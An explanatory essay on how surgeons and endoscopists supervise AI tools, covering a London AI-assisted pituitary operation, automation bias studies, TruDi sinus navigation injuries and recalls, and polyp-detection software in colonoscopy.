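In May 2026 surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London removed an 11 mm pituitary tumour from Rhys Hibbert, aged 48, while AI analysed the live video from the endoscope. The hospital announced the operation in August, after he had recovered. In an announcement reproduced by Human Progress, University College London, whose researchers built the system, called the operation the first use of AI to support a neurosurgeon in real time during surgery. According to TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026), the system flagged nerves and blood vessels by colour, and within a week Hibbert could walk without glasses or a stick. News First's *World's 1st AI-Assisted Brain Surgery, Successful* (2026) reports that the surgical team remained in full control.

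The scientific account, *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), is more modest. It describes the team's first eight patients without naming them. The first was a 48-year-old man with a macroadenoma (a tumour 1 cm or more across), so he was very probably Hibbert. The software outlined only his sella, not the vessels or nerves, and part of the outline ran over a carotid artery. This was the most dangerous kind of false positive, because the sella is where the surgeon can safely open the bone.

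The system did no harm because of how it was set up. The surgeons operated from their usual screen, which had no overlay. The outlines appeared on a second monitor, and only when someone pressed a foot pedal. The team treated the system as a training aid, not as a guide for decisions. A copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah describes displays for trainee surgeons and nurses rather than for the lead surgeon. This evidence supports the claim that the surgeons stayed in control, but not the claim that AI guided them around nerves and vessels, at least for this patient.

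Khan and colleagues' claim to be first also needs qualifying, because they cite an April 2026 preprint on software that drew boxes around structures during pituitary surgery. They claim novelty for outlining each structure pixel by pixel and testing this on a series of patients with clinical results.

The software failed to start in the second and third operations because of a fault in the computer's start-up settings. The team improved it between sessions, adding the carotid arteries from the fourth patient onwards:

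| Patient | Structures outlined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sella | Outline ran over a carotid artery |
| 4 | Sella and carotids | Sella accurate, but only the centre of the carotid bulge marked |
| 5 | Sella and carotids | Both satisfactory |
| 6 | Sella and carotids | Both only partly correct |
| 7 | Sella (carotids not visible) | Centre accurate despite distorted anatomy |
| 8 | Sella and carotids | Sella accurate, carotids better than in the previous session |

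Patient 6 had already had two operations through the nose, and patient 7's tumour had also come back. Surgeons most want help with anatomy like this, but software trained largely on more ordinary cases is likely to be weakest there. Two patients are too few to show how much weaker it is.

Before the first operation, the team tested the software on video from 13 patients it had not trained on. The Dice score against outlines drawn by surgeons was 0.86 for the sella but only 0.22 for the carotids. The software marked 13.6% of the carotid area, and 54.3% of what it marked as carotid was correct. Surgeons could not safely have assumed that unmarked bone was clear of the artery. The team then retrained the software on all the available patients, so the versions used in theatre may have been better, but Khan and colleagues give only descriptions of how those versions performed, like the ones in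 the table.

One successful operation shows that the system can run in an operating theatre, and the series strengthens that conclusion. The picture lagged by at most about a tenth of a second, nobody recorded a significant distraction, and staff found the system fairly easy to use. Neither the operation nor the series shows that patients benefited, because there was no comparison group and the hospital was already removing 150–200 pituitary tumours a year without AI. Six AI-assisted operations without a surgical complication are also weak evidence of safety. If the true complication rate were 39%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no complications in six operations.

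### Surgeons and trainees with and without the labels

The London group had earlier tested whether AI helps people find the sella. In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024) had 24 people at four levels of experience each outline the sella on six still images from operations. They then laid the software's outline over each participant's own, and participants could keep or change what they had drawn.

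| Group (six people each) | Dice score without AI | Dice score with AI | Gain | Outlines that included the centre of the sella, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 0.662 | 0.789 | 0.13 | 31 of 36 |
| Junior trainees | 0.721 | 0.801 | 0.08 | 34 of 36 |
| Intermediate trainees | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.05 | 35 of 36 |
| Experts | 0.734 | 0.745 | 0.01 | 36 of 36 |

With AI, every outline in every group included the centre. The gain was smaller for more experienced groups, as expected. Oddly, students with AI scored higher than experts with AI. Perhaps the software traced the edge of the sella better than the experts did, and they were wrong to ignore it. But the software was trained on outlines made by members of the same team that prepared the correct answers, so it may only have matched their drawing style. Two consultants working on the reference outlines agreed with each other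 only to a Dice score of 0.85. That is far better than the agreement among anaesthetists about nerves, but an expert could still lose marks for differences that don't matter to a patient.

AI also made some answers worse, lowering the students' scores on 22.2% of images and the experts' on 16.7%. (The published counts for experts are not quite consistent, since the experts changed 14 of their 36 outlines but their scores changed on 19.) The researchers picked clear images and did not plant any wrong outlines, so we can't learn much from these figures about how people would respond to a serious error such as the one over the carotid artery.

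A 2026 preprint from the group, *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, reports a test on a realistic simulator. Fifteen trainees and four experts removed a simulated tumour once with AI and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Assessors graded their technique on a standard scale for surgical skill. The average score was 19.8 with AI and 17.3 without. Trainees scored 19.2 with AI and 16.6 without, while the abstract describes the experts' performance as "high and stable".

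The averages suggest that the experts may have improved too. If all 19 surgeons completed both operations, the experts must have averaged about 20.0 without AI and 22.0 with it, a gain not much smaller than the trainees'. With only four experts, that gain could easily be chance, but so could a finding of no change. The trial gives good reason to think that AI helps trainees, but very little information about whether it helps experts, who are the people operating on patients.

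The surgeons also reported a heavier workload with AI (26.4) than without it (22.3) on a questionnaire designed for surgery. Better technique is worth the extra effort in a simulator, but in a long operation with heavy bleeding, that effort might leave the surgeon with less attention for noticing the software's mistakes.

### When the advice is wrong

To measure automation bias, researchers need to give people wrong advice on purpose. That would be unethical during a real operation, so they have done it with scans instead. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

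| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy with 12 wrong in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

Wrong suggestions misled every group, including the very experienced radiologists, who gave the right answer less than half the time. They still resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the novices, but were hardly any better at accepting correct ones.

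The last column weights the two results by the number of right and wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been correct 70% of the time. The two less experienced groups therefore added more errors than they removed, which is possible under the earlier model of supervision, and the veterans did only slightly better than the suggestions alone. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a commercial product's should be, but the radiologists would have compared less well with a more accurate system. However, the boundaries between neighbouring categories of suspicion are unclear, so some of the "errors" were probably small differences of opinion.

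*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. Sánchez is cautious about this evidence because it comes from small or non-randomised studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

There are good reasons to expect fewer uncorrected errors in pituitary surgery than in the mammography experiment, provided that the surgeon keeps using other aids. A radiologist in such an experiment chooses a category from an image and a suggestion. A pituitary surgeon can also move the endoscope, feel the bone, look at the navigation display and put the Doppler probe where they suspect the artery is. Because they open the bone gradually, they may notice that something is wrong before they do damage. If the overlay became reliable enough for surgeons to skip the Doppler check,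 they would lose much of this protection.

Other differences have the opposite effect. A surgeon can't undo a cut the way a radiologist can return to an earlier image. Blood and instruments obscure the view, and in the London series instruments also distorted the outlines. The surgeon also has less time than a radiologist to consider whether the software is right.

High stakes may make doctors more careful. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care staff. 75% said they would trust AI for a stable patient, and 44% for a critically ill one. But the patients were hypothetical and the survey did not concern images. People who say they distrust a machine may also still follow it. General wariness does not help a surgeon tell a good outline from a bad one, and it could lead them to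 reject good ones.

### When the pair does worse than the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, as they should if each can catch the other's mistakes. In this meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields, people with AI did better on average than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but not trivial. Combinations tended to outperform both when the humans were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they predate the current generation of systems, and only some of them were medical.

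This is a serious objection to the slogan that human plus AI is best. The two together do better than either alone only if the human knows when to defer. They can do worse than the AI alone if the human often follows it when it is wrong and overrules it when it is right.

Medical trials support both sides. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, no clear difference, while the model alone scored 92%. The problem was roughly the reverse of automation bias, because the doctors had access to better answers but made little use of them.

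Results in breast screening have been much better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In the completed trial, cancers found between screening rounds fell from 1.76 per 1,000 women without AI to 1.55 with it, so the extra detection did not come with more missed cancers.

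MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it. It can't show that they do better than AI alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read only by AI. Sánchez describes a different kind of screening trial, in which software working without a specialist checked 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. It found 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without disease.

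A surgeon might reply that nearly all these studies set a fixed task with a known answer, while an operation also requires choosing what to do next. In two of the London patients, for example, the tumour had invaded the cavernous sinus, a channel of veins beside the carotid artery. The surgeons planned from the start to leave some tumour behind and only take the pressure off the optic nerves. Even a perfect outline of the anatomy would not have settled that decision, which depends on how the patient weighs a remaining tumour against the risk of a stroke, and on what other treatments they could have later.

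The reply is a convincing argument against letting current software run the operation. No AI can remove a pituitary tumour alone, so the meta-analysis's comparison with AI alone cannot be made for the operation as a whole. The reply is less convincing as a reason to trust the surgeon over the software at every step. A given patch of bone either covers the carotid artery or doesn't, and if software becomes better than surgeons at telling which, a surgeon who overrules it will usually be wrong. The GPT-4 trial is also slight evidence against the reply, because its doctors faced open-ended diagnosis rather than a fixed choice, although someone had already gathered the facts and written them down.

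AI's role may also expand from labelling anatomy to advising surgeons on what to do next. *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery*, a 2026 review, describes software that recognises the stage of the operation from the video and can estimate the time remaining. In The National's *UCL surgeons pioneer AI aided brain tumour operation* (2026), Khan describes AI as reassurance for a surgeon about when to move on to the next phase.

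For now, the meta-analysis suggests that surgeons should trust the labels for some structures more than others. The London software marked so little of the carotid arteries that surgeons are surely much better at locating them, and they should give its carotid outline very little weight. For the sella, the software's overlap with the reference is close to the overlap between consultants, so a surgeon who disagrees with it has reason to look again.

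### Remedies for misplaced trust

The London display shows the software's confidence score, which is meant to keep the surgeon's trust in line with the software's accuracy. The surgeon can press a second foot pedal to see a label such as "Sella: 92%". The software assigns each pixel a probability of belonging to the sella. The percentage is the average of these probabilities over the area marked as sella, smoothed to prevent flicker. The carotid label works the same way.

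This score could help with a doubtful outline, but it is averaged only over the area the software has marked, so anything the software has missed doesn't affect it. The carotid label could show 90% while most of the artery had no outline. The software's main failing with the carotids was to leave them out, so the score is least informative where the surgeon most needs it. Khan and colleagues say that the score indicates the model's confidence and is not a direct measure of accuracy.

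There is still little evidence that such displays improve trust. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* randomised 70 clinicians to a basic or an enhanced version of the display. Khan and colleagues later claimed only that the improved interface "may" help to calibrate trust. In the operating theatre, the staff's median trust in the system was 4.3 out of 7. That seems sensible for software that outlined the sella well and the carotids poorly, but an overall score can't show whether staff trusted the right outlines.

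Training is the obvious alternative. The London team practised with the system on a simulator and had a briefing on its limitations, but they did not test whether this made anyone better at spotting errors. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors who had taken an AI literacy course were still misled by a language model's wrong advice. General teaching about AI may therefore reduce the problem but is not enough to prevent it. Practice on the specific errors a system makes, such as a sella outline that spreads sideways over the artery, seems more promising because surgeons learn where to look.

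Hospitals could also ask doctors to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing first seems to make people more reluctant to change their minds, but no better at judging when the AI is right. It is a good remedy if the doctor is good and the software is often wrong, but a poor one if the software is usually right. Participants in the 2024 pituitary study also drew their own outline first, and the AI still made some of the experts' answers worse.

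The foot pedal is a simpler measure. With the overlay off by default, the surgeon has to look at the plain anatomy first and can then turn on the outline to check their own judgment. Darla and colleagues found that 10 of the 11 clinicians they interviewed preferred alerts that they could opt into. A pedal can't prevent automation bias while the overlay is on, but it limits how long the surgeon sees the overlay and spares them a distraction during the rest of the operation. However, a surgeon who is confidently wrong about where the artery lies won't press the pedal, so an optional overlay will miss some errors that an automatic warning could catch.

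The London trial is due to continue until January 2029 with a target of 30 patients, according to its entry on Patient.info. Khan and colleagues want later studies to examine how surgeons rely on the confidence score. There will probably be few serious software errors among 30 patients, and the team can't introduce errors deliberately in real operations. In the simulator, they could move the sella outline over the carotid artery in some operations and count how many surgeons use the Doppler probe before opening the bone.

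## Sinus surgery: when the navigation display is wrong

Sinus surgeons often use a navigation display like the one in pituitary surgery, which marks the tip of an instrument on a scan. If the mark is in the wrong place, the scan still looks normal, so the surgeon can discover the error only by checking against something other than the display. A pituitary surgeon who doubts a coloured outline, by contrast, can look at the bone underneath it.

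The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the bones around the nose. When they stay inflamed for months, a surgeon may pass an endoscope up the nostril and widen their openings by removing thin walls of bone or by inflating a small balloon, a procedure called sinuplasty. The eye sockets and the floor of the skull are close by, and a carotid artery runs along each side of the sphenoid sinus, the one furthest back.

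### How surgical navigation works

A CT scan taken before the operation serves as the map. During the operation, a tracking system measures the position of the instrument. *Skull-Base Surgery*, a review of surgical navigation, describes two types of tracking system. An optical system follows markers with an infrared camera, while an electromagnetic system surrounds the head with a weak magnetic field and locates sensors within it. Both types also track a reference device on the patient so that the computer can account for head movement. The TruDi Navigation System, which Acclarent sells to ear, nose and throat surgeons, is electromagnetic.

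The tracker and the scan have separate coordinates, which registration aligns. With TruDi, a member of the team traces a probe over the patient's skin, and the computer looks for the rotation *R* and shift *t* that best fit the traced points to the skin surface on the scan. If the tracker finds the instrument tip at position *x*, the display marks it at *Rx* + *t*. Every position shown during the operation uses the same *R* and *t*, so a bad registration makes all of them wrong.

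### Where errors enter

Surgeons measure accuracy by target registration error, the distance between the true position of a point and its position on the display. *Navigation accuracy after automatic- and hybrid-surface registration* cites errors of 0.5–2.77 mm in clinical use and says surgery at the base of the skull needs an accuracy better than 1 mm.

Accuracy depends mainly on registration. The probe can dent the skin, and the traced points lie on the surface while the targets are deep in the head. This depth matters because, as *Digital 3D Technology in Pediatric Surgical Oncology*, a white paper on a different kind of surgery, explains, the error from a slightly rotated alignment grows with distance from the axis of rotation. A rotation of 3° moves a point 70 mm from the axis by about 3.7 mm, but a point 10 mm away by only 0.5 mm. The display could therefore look right at the front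 of the nose and be dangerously wrong beside the carotid artery.

Tracking adds its own errors. *Electromagnetic navigation for femoral osteotomy using high-accuracy X-ray-to-CT registration* gives one manufacturer's accuracy as 0.48 mm in ideal conditions, but warns that steel instruments and running motors can distort the magnetic field. The reference device can also slip after registration. *Novel microscope-based visual display and nasopharyngeal registration for auditory brainstem implantation* refers to a "silent loss of accuracy" during operations and cites movements of up to 3 mm for trackers stuck to the skin.

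A software error can affect just one instrument. The computer uses each instrument's stored shape to work out where its tip is. If one stored shape is wrong, the display will misplace that instrument and show the others correctly.

Many systems estimate their own accuracy after registration, and surgeons sometimes rely on that estimate. But it typically measures how closely the traced points fit the scan. A good fit on the face does not guarantee that an instrument tip 70 mm further in is where the display shows it.

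### TruDi's accuracy in 20 operations

In *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery*, Allen, Talmadge and Citardi (2024) measured TruDi's errors in 20 patients between August and December 2022. The surgeon rested the tip of an instrument against bone and saved a picture of the display. The team later used the system's event log to measure how far the displayed tip was from the nearest bone on the scan.

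The average error over 98 measurements was 0.93 mm, and 80% of the errors were 1 mm or less. The largest was 3 mm. Results were worse when a trainee had done the registration:

| Sinus | Average error, senior surgeon registered | Average error, trainee registered |
|---|---|---|
| Maxillary (cheek) | 0.93 mm | 1.8 mm |
| Ethmoid (between the eyes) | 0.77 mm | 1.1 mm |
| Frontal (forehead) | 0.70 mm | 1.5 mm |
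| Sphenoid (furthest back) | 0.81 mm | 1.8 mm |
| All | 0.81 mm | 1.5 mm |

Only 20 of the measurements followed a trainee's registration, and they probably came from about four patients. All measurements in one patient share a registration, so this is much weaker evidence than 20 separate tests. Still, earlier studies found the same pattern. It matters because the person registering the patient is often the least experienced in the room, as Martin Citardi, the senior author, says in UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024). An expert may therefore be supervising a display whose accuracy depends on a novice's work at the start of the operation.

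Citardi also says that surgeons overestimate their accuracy. This study gives that claim little support. The surgeon's estimates of the error averaged 0.84 mm, compared with a measured 0.93 mm, and the difference could easily be chance. The surgeon made the estimates afterwards at a workstation, which is easier than judging the error during an operation.

The method may slightly underestimate the system's error. If the displayed tip is displaced along a wall of bone instead of away from it, the gap to the nearest bone is zero, so no error is recorded. The surgeon reduced this problem by choosing, when possible, corners where the tip touched two or three walls. A more important limitation is that 20 operations are too few to reveal much about rare faults. If a serious fault affected one operation in 100, there would be about an 82% chance that a series of 20 didn't include it.

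### What machine learning added in 2021

TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the software uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. The company called the path feature TruPath.

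According to this description, machine learning labels the map and draws a route on it, while registration and tracking determine where the instrument appears. A wrong label or route could mislead a surgeon, but if the display shows the instrument's tip in the wrong place, the cause is more likely to be in a part of the system that doesn't need machine learning. This inference is tentative because the public description is brief. Adding AI could also cause problems indirectly if engineers introduced a fault while changing other parts of the program to accommodate it.

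### The reports and the lawsuits

Before the change, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters found that the FDA had received at least 100 since. These later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. The fluid that surrounds the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull.

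Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both have sued in Texas. Their sinuplasties took place on 23 June 2022 and 19 May 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *TruPath* page. Erin Ralph, the first patient, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to make room for her swelling brain. Donna Fernihough alleges that the company lowered its safety standards to rush the AI to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations and did not explain what the 80% was supposed to measure.

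The same surgeon performed both operations. He had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014, so unfamiliarity with the company's products is not an obvious explanation. But two cases from one surgeon are weaker evidence of a general fault than two from different hospitals would be, because they may share a cause other than the device. (His lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.)

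Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and the injuries. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

The courts have not decided who is right. An appeals court refused to let Ralph's lawyers question Acclarent under oath before she sued (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, Walker, 2024). The judges held that she had not shown that the benefit of the questioning outweighed the burden, and they did not rule on whether the AI was defective. Both lawsuits were still in progress when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026. How courts should divide liability among the AI supplier, the manufacturer and the surgeon is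 still an open question (Bishop, *AI Litigation Update*).

### Why more reports need not mean a higher rate

Nobody has published how many operations either count covers, so the rise from eight reports to 100 may be less alarming than it looks. The table below combines the real report counts with invented numbers of operations.

| Period | Operations (invented) | Reports | Reports per 1,000 operations |
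|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 8 | 0.8 |
| After AI, if total use was 4 times as high | 40,000 | 100 | 2.5 |
| After AI, if total use was 12.5 times as high | 125,000 | 100 | 0.8 |
| After AI, if total use was 20 times as high | 200,000 | 100 | 0.5 |

The later period was also longer, about four years compared with three. For the rate to have stayed the same, surgeons would have had to use TruDi about nine times as often per year. Such a large increase is possible for a product that was new at the start.

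People may also have become more willing to report problems, partly because a recall letter in September 2023 asked hospitals to tell the company about any problems with the system. If total use tripled and the share of problems that people reported rose fourfold, reports would rise twelvefold with no change in safety. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of the same incident. But hospitals may fail to report many incidents, so the true number of problems could be higher than 100.

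A report also does not confirm a fault. Reuters describes 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one. Medtronic has an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the example shows how much can change when somebody examines the data. Reuters also found that at least 115 of at least 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's list of AI products mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may include software faults that the person reporting could not recognise, because a surgeon who sees the tip in the wrong place usually can't tell whether the cause is the registration, a slipped tracker or the program.

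The reports justify an investigation, but they don't show that AI made TruDi more dangerous. An investigator would want the number of operations with each version of the software, and the event logs from the operations that went wrong. According to Allen and colleagues, TruDi records all its activity during a case, and engineers with the right tools can replay it. If the logs from the two Texas operations survive, they could show what the surgeon saw on the display. Comparing that with scans of the injury might reveal whether the display was wrong. But the replay tools are not on sale, and Allen and colleagues depended on the engineering team at another company, Biosense Webster, for their data.

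### Two recalls and a study of many

The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) is firmer evidence that TruDi's display has sometimes been wrong. It records a recall that Acclarent began on 21 September 2023. With one version of the software, the display could show the tip of a curette (a scraping instrument) somewhere other than its true position. The possible harms included a leak of fluid from around the brain, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the curette with the system until they installed a new version of the software. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change".

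Integra began another recall on 3 October 2025. According to FDA (2025), certain versions of an instrument adapter might not achieve the specified accuracy when used with the device that tracks the patient. The problem seems to be mismatched parts.

Neither notice attributes the fault to AI. The phrase "software design change" could refer to a change to a machine-learning feature or just as easily to a mistake in the stored dimensions of the curette. Although Ralph's lawyer mentioned a recall in court, the 2023 recall is also poor evidence for the lawsuits, because it concerned a curette and Ralph's operation used a balloon.

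Whatever its cause, the 2023 fault could have been hard for a surgeon to catch because it affected a particular instrument with a particular software version. A surgeon who checked the display with the ordinary probe could have found it accurate, then been misled when using the curette. Years of good experience with the system would not have helped much, and might have made the surgeon less suspicious after an update.

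Early faults like this may be common in AI devices. Reuters cites a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, who linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. They found that 43% of the recalls came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device. According to Reuters, this is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

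The study suggests that hospitals should be especially careful with an AI device in its first year, when surgeons also know least about how it fails. But it counts all recalls of devices that contain AI, including those with other causes, so TruDi's adapter recall would count. The number of authorised AI devices has also doubled since 2022, and many have not been on the market long enough to have a late recall, which alone would raise the share of early recalls. A company that monitors its product closely may also recall it sooner than a careless competitor.

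### Evidence that does not come from the display

Ralph's lawyer told the court that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The records are under a protective order. If the lawyer described them correctly, they would show that a qualified surgeon's presence does little to protect the patient when the surgeon has no warning of a problem, though they would not prove that the display was wrong.

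In the earlier model of supervision, *c* is the share of the machine's errors that the supervisor catches. In navigation, *c* is roughly *q* × *d*, where *q* is the share of errors for which the surgeon has evidence independent of the display, and *d* is the share of those that the surgeon notices and acts on. Suppose *d* is 90%. If the surgeon has independent evidence for 90% of errors in an open, well-lit sinus, they catch 81% of all errors. If they have it for only 20% when the instrument is out of sight, they catch 18%. Automation bias lowers *d*, and training and attention can raise it again, but if *q* is near zero the surgeon still misses nearly all errors.

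The direct view through the endoscope is usually the best independent check on the display. If the display shows the instrument tip in the eye socket but the surgeon can see it in the middle of the nose, the display is wrong. This check fails when blood covers the lens, or when disease or earlier surgery has removed the usual landmarks, which is also when surgeons most want navigation. It can also fail in a sinuplasty, because the balloon may pass through a narrow opening and out of sight.

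Surgeons can also touch a known landmark with an instrument and see whether the display shows the tip in the right place. *Digital 3D Technology in Pediatric Surgical Oncology* recommends comparing a landmark on the screen with the real one, even if the calculated error is low, and Allen and colleagues advise repeating the check throughout the operation. Repeating it matters because the tracker can slip after a check. Surgeons should choose a landmark near where they are about to work, because of the rotation problem, and touch it with the instrument they are about to use. The method depends on the surgeon recognising the landmark correctly, and it is too coarse to detect an error of a millimetre or so.

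A new CT scan or a live X-ray can show the instrument and the surrounding bone in the same picture, without the tracker. But many operating theatres have no CT scanner, and each scan takes time, exposes the patient to more radiation and shows the instrument's position at only one moment. If the team uses the new scan only to update the map and then goes back to following the mark on the display, a tracking error can persist. *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality*, a study of epilepsy surgery, treats the accuracy of the images, the tracking equipment and the registration separately, and better images improve only some of these.

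Extra equipment does not always provide independent evidence of an instrument's position. A company was monitoring Ralph's nervous system during her operation, and her lawyer said its representative indicated that everything seemed to be working properly. This monitoring can detect problems in the nerves or brain, but it does not show where a balloon is. A second screen showing the position TruDi reports would not help either, because it would repeat the same error.

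### What supporters and critics of supervision can conclude

Supporters of expert supervision can argue that these cases show why the expert must stay. A machine that moved the instrument by itself, using only the faulty position, could not have noticed the mistake. A surgeon who knows the anatomy can at least look through the endoscope, feel the bone and stop. On this view, hospitals should ensure that surgeons can operate without navigation and that they treat the display as one source of evidence among several. The 2023 recall supports this, because a surgeon who compared the curette's real position with the displayed one could have found the fault without knowing anything about the software.

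Critics can reply that a qualified surgeon was in charge of both Texas operations and the patients still had strokes. If the display did mislead the surgeon, then requiring a human to stay in control didn't prevent the harm. These critics would put more effort into better sensors, automatic warnings when the tracker slips, and tests of every instrument after every update. This is a strong argument that supervision isn't sufficient, but a weaker one against requiring it. The reports cover only operations in which something went wrong, so they leave out those in which a surgeon saw that the display was off and ignored the display.

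The critics' alternative also depends on good engineering and testing. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers can satisfy the FDA's rules for most AI devices by citing earlier devices without AI, without testing the new ones on patients. Current and former FDA scientists also said that about 15 of the 40 staff in the unit that assesses medical AI had left or lost their jobs since early 2025. A spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting.

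Neither argument is a reason to give up navigation. Allen and colleagues cite research in which it reduced both minor and major complications of sinus surgery, so a display that is occasionally wrong may still be much better than none. To catch errors before an irreversible step, a hospital could require a landmark check with the same instrument before anyone removes bone next to an artery, and an X-ray or other independent confirmation before anyone inflates a balloon they can't see.

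AI might provide some of the independent evidence. Software like the London group's finds anatomy in the live endoscope picture without using the registration. If it marked a carotid artery where the navigation display showed safe bone, the surgeon would have a reason to stop. Both systems could still fail at once when a tumour or earlier surgery has distorted the anatomy, and neither could detect a balloon hidden inside a sinus. Even so, software with different inputs may be a better check on the display than a second surgeon looking at the same screen.

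## Colonoscopy: whether doctors keep the skill to work without AI

A surgeon who stops trusting a navigation display has to rely on their own knowledge of the anatomy. Any rule that puts an expert in charge of AI depends on the expert keeping this knowledge after years of working with AI. The first clinical evidence on whether experts keep it comes from colonoscopy.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to its far end, then withdraws it slowly while inspecting the wall for polyps. Some of these small growths are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over several years, so the endoscopist usually removes them during the procedure. Adenomas are easy to overlook, and Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026), in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, estimate that colonoscopy misses about 22–26% of them.

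### Detection software and the adenoma detection rate

Detection software runs a neural network on the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, sometimes also playing a sound. The endoscopist decides whether the box contains a polyp, a fold or a reflection, and whether to remove any polyp. The software does not steer the camera, so it can find only what the endoscopist brings into view.

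Doctors supervising this software have to reject boxes drawn around things that aren't polyps and notice polyps the software hasn't marked. Finding an unmarked polyp takes the same skill as working without AI, so doctors would get worse at it if that skill declined.

The usual measure of that skill is the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. A patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. Hospitals track the rate because patients of endoscopists with higher rates tend to have fewer bowel cancers later. But the rate also depends on the patients, because adenomas are much more common in older people and somewhat more common in men.

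### Results in trials and in routine practice

In randomised trials, the software clearly helps endoscopists find more. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it, a relative rise of about a fifth.

*Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius* (Seager, Sharp and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the larger trials, which ran in 12 English hospitals between 2021 and 2023. The trial randomised 2,032 adults to colonoscopy with or without GI Genius, a detection program that Medtronic sells. About 60% came for screening and the rest for surveillance or because of symptoms. Endoscopists found an average of 1.56 adenomas per procedure with the software and 1.21 without it, an adjusted difference of 0.36 (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.57).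 The pathologists who examined the tissue did not know which group a patient was in, but the endoscopists did, which may have affected how hard they searched.

Results in ordinary practice have been weaker. Zhou's hospital, Stanford, tried GI Genius for three months and found a detection rate of 40.1% with it and 41.8% without, so the endoscopy unit stopped using it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies and an international trial in everyday settings, neither of which found a benefit for experienced endoscopists.

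Many of the extra adenomas are also small. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by finding more adenomas under 10 mm. The smallest polyps rarely become cancer, and removing them takes time and carries a small risk of bleeding. Some of the extra findings are more serious. In 22 of the trials in the meta-analysis, endoscopists found advanced growths (cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancer) in 12.7% of patients with AI and 11.5% without it.

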